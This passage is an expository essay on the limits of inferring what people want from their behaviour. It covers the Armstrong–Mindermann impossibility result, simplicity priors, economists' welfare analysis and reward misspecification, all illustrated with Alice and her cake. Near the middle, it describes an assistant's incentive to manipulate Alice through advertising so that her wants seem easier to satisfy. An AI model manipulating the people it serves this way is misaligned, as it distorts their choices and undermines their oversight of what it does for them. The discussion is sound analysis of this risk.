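Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. The proof is that one planner outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. They rightly call the result trivial, but it means that compatibility with Alice's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, whether she loves cake, hates it, or cares only about pigeons.

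Watching Alice in more environments doesn't help either. Amin and Singh showed that observing a rational person in new environments can remove much of the ambiguity about their rewards. But Alice's full policy already covers what she would do if the bakery moved or sold a cake with no after-effects, and the planner in the proof reproduces all of it. If the learner knew her planner, only the ordinary ambiguity described earlier would remain. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out that ambiguity for all the common models of behaviour.

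The same gap appears in the Bayesian method, which needs the probability of Alice's behaviour under each reward function:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p).$$

This cannot be calculated without $P(p)$, the prior probability of each planner. The earlier calculation, with Alice buying cake on 80% of evenings, put all of the prior probability on a Boltzmann-rational planner with $\beta=1$. Suppose the learner also allows $\beta=-1$, which describes someone who picks *worse* options more often. Then it has two explanations that give every record of evenings exactly the same probability. Either buying is worth 1.39 more to Alice and she tends to choose well, or buying is worth 1.39 less to her and she tends to choose badly. A learner that starts with even odds between them will still have even odds after a thousand evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument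 that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

They also ask whether an assistant could play safe, by finding a policy that does tolerably well whatever Alice wants. They take the answer from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. For any policy $\pi$ that the assistant follows,

$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi').$$

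The right-hand side is half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The bound holds because flipping the sign of every reward flips the sign of every policy's value, so the assistant's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ add up to the full gap between the best and worst policies for $R$. At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half the gap. For example, suppose an evening with cake is worth either 1 or −1 to Alice, and an evening without cake is worth the opposite. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, always doing the wrong thing has a regret of 40. An assistant that brings cake every other day, on average, has a regret of 20 whichever is true, and no other plan has a lower worst-case regret.

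This is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones that nobody would take seriously. It measures how badly a designer could do by assuming nothing, but a real designer would assume something. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers also objected that the result wasn't new, because an unknown planner plays the same role as the unknown corruption in Everitt and colleagues' theorem. The reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise simplicity instead, where their contribution was original.

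### Three explanations that fit everybody

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule would not exclude the planner in the proof above, because that planner is among the simplest available. They construct three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy.

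The *indifferent* planner $p_\pi$ from the proof goes with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this explanation, Alice buys cake without wanting it or anything else.

The *greedy* planner $p_g$ picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It is paired with the reward function $R_\pi$, which gives 1 for the action the person actually takes in each state and 0 for any other. Under this pairing, Alice wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. Armstrong observed in a short talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be of this kind, and they imply that every decision anyone has ever made was the best one possible.

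The *anti-greedy* planner $-p_g$ picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and is paired with the reward function $-R_\pi$. Under this pairing, Alice always does what she hates most.

The table lists these pairs beside one of the sensible explanations from earlier, in which Alice is weak-willed. The numbers include the after-effects of the cake.

| Explanation | Value of buying | Value of walking on | What she loses each evening by buying | What an assistant maximising her reward would do |
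|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | 1 | 0 | 0 | Keep her buying cake |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for whatever she does | −1 | 0 | 1 | Stop her buying cake |
| Weak-willed planner, reward for cake and for good sleep | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Suggest another way home |

The anti-greedy pair seems to lead to sensible advice about cake, but only by accident. An assistant that believed it would also stop Alice from locking her front door and ringing her mother.

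### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann compare explanations by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. A million sevens in a row have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest program has to list them. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of program it needs.

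The shortest program for any pair compatible with Alice's policy can be extended to output each of the degenerate pairs. One added instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which gives her policy. For the indifferent pair, another instruction turns that policy into a planner that ignores the reward, and the program attaches a zero reward function. The greedy pair needs a reward function that checks whether an action is the one her policy would take, plus a loop that picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs the same additions and two minus signs. These additions are short, however complicated Alice is. Since the method also works on the simplest compatible pair, each degenerate pair is at most a few instructions longer than that one.

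The length of those additions depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *$c$-reasonable* if these conversions never add more than $c$ bits. They prove that in such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the simplest compatible pair.

They prove a similar result about negation. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what $p$ would do. The two minus signs cancel, so if $(p,R)$ is compatible with a policy, then $(-p,-R)$ is too, and the two pairs have nearly the same complexity. In the negated version of the weak-willed Alice, she dislikes cake, enjoys sleeping badly, and always picks whatever is worst for her in the moment. An assistant that believed this would try to help her by withholding cake and disturbing her sleep.

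The two extra minus signs in $(-p,-R)$ don't show that it is more contrived than $(p,R)$, because they depend on which version somebody wrote down first. Control engineers routinely write programs that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and these programs are neither longer nor stranger as a result. If one version is a few bits shorter, that may be an accident of how the programming language handles "highest" and "lowest". More data can't correct the accident, because the two pairs make the same predictions.

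Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity, such as one that penalises programs for running slowly as well as for being long. The indifferent pair does well on this measure, since it takes no longer to run than the policy. The greedy pair is slower if it has to work out what Alice would do once for every action it checks. But if planners can read the reward function's source code, a slightly modified greedy planner can recognise this kind of reward function, run Alice's policy once and copy the answer.

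One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, since each has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function, but it still allows mixtures of them, such as an Alice who wants nothing on half of her evenings and wants whatever she does on the rest. Each new rule removes some silly pairs and leaves others, and whoever adds the rules decides which pairs are silly using their own idea of what people are like.

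### Is the sensible explanation really more complicated?

So far, the argument shows only that the degenerate pairs are *close* to the simplest, not that Occam's razor picks the wrong pair. This is a weak result, because a simplicity prior halves a pair's probability with every extra bit of complexity. If $c$ is 100 bits, the sensible pair could still be the simplest of all, and the prior could favour it over the degenerate ones by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that the result in an earlier draft would mean little without an upper limit on the constant. The published version doesn't give a limit and instead relies on a $c$ that feels "intuitively low enough".

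The argument therefore also requires that the sensible pair be far from the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and argue for it informally. A sensible (or "reasonable") pair is one that matches human judgements about what is rational. They can't define it more precisely, because a precise definition would more or less solve the problem.

Their main argument is that human biases are detailed, and a sensible account of a person has to capture that detail. A planner that always grabbed the immediate reward would be simple, but it wouldn't fit Alice, who also goes to the dentist. A sensible account of her has to imply when her willpower fails and by how much. Other biases are just as detailed. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A sensible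 account has to imply how strong anchoring is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The sensible pair generates Alice's behaviour and also a long table of how much she loses by it in each situation. The degenerate pairs generate the same behaviour with a trivial table, in which she loses either nothing or the same amount in every situation. A program that produces both the behaviour and the long table should be longer than one that produces only the behaviour, unless the table follows from the behaviour in some simple way.

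Armstrong and Mindermann think that no simple rule separates wants from mistakes, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about which is which. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people's answers contradict standard decision theory. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Any particular way of dividing a person's behaviour into wants and mistakes would then contain information about whoever divided it. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

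Some of this disagreement may disappear on reflection. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen reports an experiment in which people first said which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit. This suggests that people share more ideas about rationality than their initial choices show. An assumption is still needed, though, because someone has to decide that the revised choice, rather than the original, shows what the person wants.

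A more serious gap in the argument is that the sensible pair's complexity doesn't show that its rivals are simpler, since Alice's behaviour is complicated too. The comparison depends on whether the shortest program for her behaviour already computes it from her wants and her faulty planning. If it does, the sensible pair is the simplest one, the table of losses adds almost no length, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they contain the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs are all consistent with this. Gorman and Armstrong restate the result in terms of information, as $H(R,p)>H(\pi)$, meaning that knowing a person's reward function and planner tells you more than knowing her policy. That is true whenever several pairs lead to one policy, but it doesn't follow that the sensible pair is more complex than its rivals.

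The argument would also seem to show that Occam's razor is no use in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws acting on initial conditions. One could equally say that the initial conditions are empty and the law is that everything happens as it does, or that the initial conditions are a complete list of events and the laws do nothing. Neither explanation is much longer than the shortest description of the history, because each can include that description. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated and contain more information than the bare list of events, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing.

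The comparison shows that the informal arguments are weaker than they look, but the physicist and the assistant need different things. A physicist who wants predictions, including predictions of experiments that nobody has done yet, can use any pair that gets them right. Alice's full policy specifies what she would do in every hypothetical situation, so all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. They differ only in what they imply would be good for her, which is what the assistant needs to know.

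Occam's razor would work only if the simplest description of how a brain produces behaviour were something like a reward function and a separate planner. This seems unlikely. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of a complicated mess of interacting processes, shaped by evolution. He suspects that any principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to maximise. If the simplest description of Alice has forty interacting parts, someone still has to decide which of them are her wants. The conjecture is probably true for this reason, more than for the reasons in the paper.

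The choice of language could also change the result. Kolmogorov complexities in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but depending on the languages, that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some languages the sensible pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair is enormously long. A more realistic language, with built-in terms for temptation, embarrassment and wishful thinking, would make many sensible explanations short, and might even make them the shortest. But whoever designed that language would have supplied the understanding of people that the razor was supposed to provide.

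### Evidence from beyond behaviour

Alice's remark that she wants to stop is also part of her policy, so every degenerate pair predicts it along with her purchases. The remark is evidence against the greedy pair only if we assume that what people say about their wants is usually sincere and well informed. That assumption is reasonable, but her behaviour can't establish it.

Examining how she reasons is more promising, because the theorem covers only policies. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example with another Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat it only if he holds a pair of tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have judged from his confidence that she will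 probably lose, and be calling to flatter him. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. We can't tell from her action which version she is, and we can tell from the code only if the variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability. In a brain, the variables have no labels, so someone has to define what makes a pattern of neurons a belief about winning or a wish to lose. Armstrong's later proposal starts from this kind of internal evidence and tries to supply those definitions.

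Another option is to collect behaviour from people whose rewards are known. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, conclude from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a method must either assume how people behave or learn it from data. They train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, and it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit planner. They prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, this approaches the best possible guess, provided that people behave the same way in training and in use. An experimenter can create such examples by asking someone to move a block to a marked spot, but it is much harder to see who could provide the correct labels for Alice and her cake.

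### How people read each other

People divide each other's behaviour into wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that we can infer what someone is trying to do even from actions that fail, and so step in to help. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed people a character who set off for a vegetarian café, passed a doughnut shop on the way, and behaved oddly, then asked them to explain his behaviour in their own words. Most of the answers fell into a few categories, such as what the character liked, what he wrongly believed, and whether he gave in to temptation. The three most common categories also ranked highest in a computer model with the same possibilities built in.

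The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people can't infer what others want from observation and a bias towards simple explanations alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must also share *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. No amount of behaviour can establish a normative assumption, because compatible pairs that violate it predict the same behaviour as those that satisfy it. One normative assumption that would settle Alice's case is that what a person says calmly at noon counts for more than what she does while smelling fresh bread.

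Many normative assumptions seem too obvious to state. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this isn't a good thing. Other assumptions cover how to settle conflicts within one person, such as a rule that moral values outrank tastes, or how to extend that person's preferences to new situations. Gorman and Armstrong think that writing out a full list by hand would be hopelessly complicated. Programmers may also add some assumptions without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors in the data. Learning values therefore has to be at least semi-supervised, as Gorman and Armstrong put it, with the assumptions serving as the labelled examples.

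People can agree about each other's mistakes and still be wrong. A whole society could share a wrong assumption, and Miller's comparison of Americans and Indians suggests that some assumptions are held in one country but not in another. Still, an assistant that judged Alice roughly as her friends do would avoid all the degenerate explanations, and that may be as much as anyone can reasonably ask of it.

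The assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose a shop runs a devious advert and Alice starts buying two slices. She may be rational and now want two slices, or the advert may have overridden her planner while her wants stayed the same. Both explanations fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant has an incentive to favour the first explanation. Manipulating Alice can raise the reward it expects to deliver if it gives even a small probability to her really wanting what the manipulation makes her pursue, and if what she pursues is easy to provide.

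### The same problem in economics

Economists traditionally judge how well off people are by what they choose, and some of them have reached a similar result by a different route. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, keep the assumption that people are perfectly rational and still find that any behaviour is consistent with any claim about what makes people better off. The reason is that a person's well-being can depend on the options she had as well as on the one she took. Writing $u(x\mid\{x,y\})$ for how well off she is when she picks $x$ from a choice of $x$ and $y$, they consider someone with these preferences:

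$$u(\text{death}\mid\{\text{death}\})>u(\text{cake}\mid\{\text{cake, death}\})>u(\text{death}\mid\{\text{cake, death}\}).$$

Suppose a woman chooses cake over a painful death whenever she is offered the choice, but would be happiest if the death were unavoidable. Her choices cannot reveal this preference. Even asking her to choose between having that choice and not having it would make the death avoidable again.

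A milder version of this is quite believable about cake, though nobody believes it about death. Alice may be best off on a street with no bakery, where she walks home without thinking about cake. If there is a bakery, resisting may be so unpleasant that she is better off buying cake. Buying is then rational every evening, but she would still be better off if the bakery closed. Kőszegi and Rabin add that she might never choose to avoid the bakery, because taking the long way home would mean admitting that she is weak. A woman who wrongly expects to resist tomorrow would behave the same way, and they say we can't distinguish the two from simple observations.

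Kőszegi and Rabin are more hopeful than Armstrong and Mindermann about what to do next. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they propose starting with a situation where someone's preferences are obvious, using it to identify the person's mistakes, and then using those mistakes to infer less obvious preferences. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row, and a woman can bet on the next flip. If she bets on heads and heads comes up, she wins a dollar with probability 0.55. If she bets on tails and tails comes up, she wins a dollar with probability 0.45. She bets on tails. If we assume that she likes a dollar equally well whichever way the coin lands, she must believe that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

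Now suppose that after six heads she prefers to get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, and after six tails she prefers the reverse. If we know about her fallacy, we can conclude that she prefers blueberries, since she assigns them to the side she thinks is more likely. As Kőszegi and Rabin put it, preferences can be "revealed by behavior, even though they are not implemented by behavior".

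The claim that she values money independently of coin tosses is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Without it, one could explain all her bets by supposing that she is rational and enjoys betting against streaks. But the assumption is extremely weak, and we can infer a lot by combining it with the data.

Kőszegi and Rabin suggest asking people to bet on their own future choices. Each morning we could offer Alice a small sum for correctly predicting whether she will buy cake that evening. If she always predicts that she won't and always does, then she is wrong about what she will do, provided that she wants the money. But the bets wouldn't show whether her mistake is buying the cake or resolving in the morning not to.

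In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid judging which choices are mistakes. In their proposal, a person is better off with $x$ than with $y$ if, roughly, she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. This standard never overrules her choices and needs no theory of her mental processes. They acknowledge that it leaves some questions unanswered. If Alice always buys cake at the bakery door but turns it down when she can order ahead in the morning, neither having cake nor going without it is better for her by this standard. If she takes it in both situations, cake counts as better for her, despite her wish to stop. The proposal assumes that people's choices should decide what is good for them, and Alice might reject that assumption.

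Other economists assume that people learn from experience. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) treats mistakes as the result of cognitive limits and supposes that they disappear once a person has tried the options. Alice has eaten the cake and slept badly hundreds of times, so by this standard she wants it. But experience doesn't always prevent mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues, who asked long-term heroin addicts how much they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a fixed time in the future. Those who had just had a dose offered significantly less than those who were craving one, although they were all choosing for the same future situation and had been in it many times.

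## What goes wrong when the assumed model of the human is wrong

Every learner has to assume a model of the human, and that model will be partly false. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, an exact account of how preferences turn into behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The practical question is therefore how far off the inferred rewards are when the model is only roughly right. Some errors in the model do no harm, while others lead the learner to infer, with confidence, the opposite of what the person wants.

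### When more data makes it worse

Suppose a slice of cake gives Alice 4 units of pleasure at once, but bad sleep later takes away 5.2. Buying it is worth 4 − 5.2 = −1.2 to her, compared with walking on. But in the shop she counts later harms at half their real size, a tendency known as present bias, so the cake feels worth 4 − 2.6 = 1.4. If her choices are otherwise Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, she buys it on about 80% of evenings.

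A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=1$ and does not model present bias will infer that buying is worth about 1.4 more to her than walking on. The true value is −1.2, so the inference has the wrong sign, and more evenings of data only strengthen it. Under the learner's model, someone with the true value would buy cake on 23% of evenings. After 8 purchases in 10 evenings, the record is about 1,400 times as likely under the wrong value as under the true one. After 80 purchases in 100 evenings, it is more than $10^{31}$ times as likely. An assistant that acted on this inference would bring her cake every evening, leaving her 1.2 worse off each time, whereas on her own she loses only 0.96 per evening on average.

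A weaker bias would do less damage. If Alice counted later harm at 90%, the cake would feel worth −0.68 and she would buy it on 34% of evenings. The learner would infer that same value, which is too high but has the right sign. The sign flips once she counts later harm at less than about 77%. The error grows steadily with the bias, and it can flip the sign here because the pleasure and the harm nearly cancel. If the later harm from a slice were 12, even half of that would put her off, and the learner would correctly infer that cake is bad for her.

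Some other kinds of data would reveal that something is wrong. If Alice could order her cake in the morning, the pleasure and the downside would both lie in the future, so she would halve both. The cake would feel worth −0.6, and she would order it on 35% of mornings, while the learner would predict 80%. But a learner that cannot represent present bias might conclude that she dislikes ordering in advance. The impossibility theorem implies that her behaviour can't establish whether the morning or the evening choice is the mistake.

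### Predicting well for the wrong reasons

Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to how researchers train these systems. Machine learning is good at predicting what people can observe and check, such as someone's next action, but nobody observes a reward function. If a false reward function predicts the actions well enough, nothing in the training corrects it.

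In one example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A system that correctly infers her goal could be right every day, but if it has a wrong model of how she pursues that goal and mispredicts two days, it will score lower than the first system. The first system's error shows up mainly when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, it will wrongly predict that she continues with the boring task.

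The available data make this mistake more likely. Websites usually have short records of many people, and even the long records leave out what happens offline. A student may read course notes online most days to pass an exam and get an internship, but the record will contain a lot of reading and perhaps no trace of the exam or the internship.

Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable, but not guaranteed, that a system that understands a person's goal will predict the details of their work better, because people who work towards a goal do the work differently from people who enjoy it. Linguists had good grounds to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet the language models that best predicted the next word made little use of it.

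Steinhardt and Evans also ran the inference on a simulated procrastinator, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. The work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings an unknown reward that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A fully rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, but she writes it on the ninth. One learner assumed that she was rational apart from random slips. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished, its estimate rose only to about where it had started, because it now attributed all her choices to noise. A second learner allowed that she might discount the future in a way that makes her put things off. It never became confident that she didn't care about the paper, but it avoided that mistake only because Steinhardt and Evans had included the right bias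 among its options.

### False beliefs

A wrong assumption about what someone knows can be as harmful as a wrong assumption about how she chooses. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. If a person keeps forgetting her passwords, a learner that doesn't model forgetting may conclude that she likes resetting them.

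A false belief could also explain Alice's purchases. Suppose she has no present bias but thinks a slice will do her 2.6 units of harm later, when it will really do 5.2. The cake again feels worth 1.4 to her, and she buys it exactly as often as before. But if the assistant tells her the true figure and she believes it, she will cut her purchases to 23% of evenings, whereas the present-biased Alice, who already knew it, will go on as before.

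Beliefs are hard to infer even when the observer knows what someone wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this for AI agents in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent always does what it expects to work best and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in familiar circumstances. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 works for all patients with good blood pressure, while treatment 0 works for half of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients.

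Now suppose that every patient starts taking a second drug, which makes their blood pressure good. The AI might expect treatment 1 to work for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. Or it might expect treatment 1 to work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, because people whose blood pressure is naturally good may respond differently from people who need a drug for it. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

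In this example, the advantage the AI expects from treatment 1 could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If its beliefs about familiar cases may also be slightly wrong, the range becomes −0.55 to 0.88. Watching the agent in several environments can narrow this range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

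Someone observing Alice has a harder task. Her beliefs may be false even about her own street, she doesn't always do what she thinks is best, and the observer still has to work out her reward function.

### Options the person never considered

A learner also has to assume what else a person could have done. Steinhardt and Evans note that if it wrongly assumes she could have taken some action, it may infer that she strongly dislikes that action. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing that the shop also has a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

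To find out which errors of this kind do the most harm, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person showing a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava. The person picked the best route from one list of options, but the robot assumed she had picked from a different list. The robot inferred from her choice how she felt about lava and long routes, then planned its own route. The table shows how much worse this robot did, on average, than one that knew her real list. Each row covers 24 trials.

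| Whose list had the best route | The robot's list, compared with the person's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Too short | 0.04 |
| Both | Too long | −0.04 |
| Both | Some routes missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's | Too long | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's | Some routes missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that these losses and gains cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. But real errors may well be mostly in one direction. For example, a robot that can see every shelf will usually overestimate what a shopper has noticed.

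The losses in the last row come from a few very bad trials. The typical trial had no loss, but the worst had a loss of 24.7. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and picked the least bad. The robot's list contained that route and several better ones, so her choice was the worst on the list, and the robot inferred that she was trying to spend as long as possible in the lava.

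Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. The advice fits the table, but long lists also cause errors, such as the peanut mistake. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because she took "goal" to mean the place to stop. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this extra route led to a loss of 0.666.

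### How far a small error can spread

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which false human models still lead to the right answer. Let $f$ be the human model that the learner assumes and $g$ the way the person really behaves, so that each turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward function is $R^*$, a learner with unlimited data will settle on some $R_h$ for which

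$$f(R_h)=g(R^*).$$

The assumed model *tolerates* the error if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Two reward functions can be called equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when the best policy is unavailable and an assistant has to choose among the others.

By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of $\beta$. If Alice's $\beta$ is really 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers rewards that are twice too large but in the right order. The model is robust to more kinds of error if only the best policy has to be right. A Boltzmann learner assumes that the option someone picks most often is the best one for her, so it finds the best policy for anyone who, in each choice, picks the best option more often than any other single option, whatever the pattern of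 her mistakes. Alice doesn't meet this condition because she usually chooses wrong.

The perfect-maximiser model tolerates no errors by either standard. Perfect maximisers whose rewards have the same best policies behave identically, so behaviour that differs from the model will mislead the learner about at least some reward functions.

A standard of this kind treats a slightly wrong answer and a completely wrong one alike. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), instead uses a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two reward functions with nothing in common are about 0.7 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can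 be 0.5 or more from the true one. The same holds for an error in the transition probabilities. Both results apply whether the human is modelled as a perfect maximiser, as Boltzmann-rational or with the causal entropy model.

The cause is potential shaping, a change to the reward function that leaves behaviour unchanged only at one discount factor. Suppose the learner assumes $\gamma=0.95$ and settles on a reward function that gives Alice 950 for entering the bakery and takes away 1,000 when she leaves a step later. At 0.95 the two cancel, so scaling both numbers up or down together wouldn't affect the learner's predictions. If her true discount factor is 0.94, the 1,000 counts for only 940 at the moment she enters, and each visit appears to earn her 10. An assistant that planned with this reward function and the true discount factor would keep sending her into the shop for no reason. Published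 estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary a good deal, so a real learner's error could easily be larger than 0.01.

Errors about transitions work similarly. Suppose the learner thinks that cake ruins Alice's sleep half the time. It could add 100 to her reward when she sleeps well after cake and subtract 100 when she sleeps badly, because it expects the two to average to zero. If the true chance of bad sleep is 51%, these changes lower her expected reward by 2 per slice.

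Skalse and Abate also prove that, under any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, very different reward functions can lead to almost the same policy. For example, if buying cake is worth 0.01 to Alice, she buys it on 50.25% of evenings, and if it is worth −0.01, on 49.75%. The two reward functions are opposites, but a tiny error in the human model or the data could lead the AI to infer the wrong one. This result is less alarming, because the mistake hardly matters to Alice if she really is almost indifferent. It would matter if she cared a great deal but chose nearly at random.

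### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although their first theorem is discouraging. They describe the reward function by a list of unknown numbers $\theta$ and measure the learner's error by the squared distance between the inferred $\tilde\theta$ and the true $\theta^*$. The theorem shows that when actions can vary continuously, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner assumes and the error can still be more than half of its largest possible value.

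Suppose Alice can eat any fraction of a slice, and the learner has only one record, in which she ate all of it. It infers that she likes whole slices. In fact she wants almost none, but she has a weakness for amounts between a whole slice and a crumb less. That range is so narrow that she hardly ever lands in it, so her behaviour barely differs from the learner's model of her, but the only record comes from that range. Hong and colleagues call such cases adversarial, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded actions, and consider them unlikely in practice.

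Their second theorem rules out quirks of this kind and limits the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is how the person really behaves, and $\tilde\pi$ is the learner's model of how someone with the same rewards would behave. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The theorem requires the probability of each action to be strongly log-concave in the rewards, and $c$ measures how strong the log-concavity is. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that some simple cases break this rule. In one small maze, going up is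 best when the unknown reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

Alice's case is consistent with the rule as long as her possible rewards stay within some finite range. The learner gets the sign wrong because her present bias makes the error in the human model large. The model predicts that a woman with her rewards would buy cake on 23% of evenings, but she buys it on 80%.

Hong and colleagues show that when the human has false beliefs about transitions or is short-sighted, the difference in behaviour grows at most in proportion to the bias. These bounds are very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.95, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows a $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of up to 16, while Alice's is only about 0.7. The theorems are therefore a good reason to improve human models, but they can't show that any particular model is good enough.

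Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance because it makes rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 look almost the same even though they call for opposite actions. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume the data determine a single reward function, which is usually false. This assumption explains most of the difference between the two papers, because it rules out potential shaping, which turns a small error in the discount factor into a large error in the rewards.

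A small error in the human model will probably do little harm if the designer has reduced the reward function to a few unknown numbers that the data can determine. Villin and colleagues also assume a reward function built from known features, and their guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows. If the learner may assign any reward to any situation, a small error can do much more harm. The designer can avoid this by restricting the possible reward functions, but must then make sure that the true one is still among them, which is much easier for a parking manoeuvre than for everything Alice cares about.

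### Simulated people and real ones

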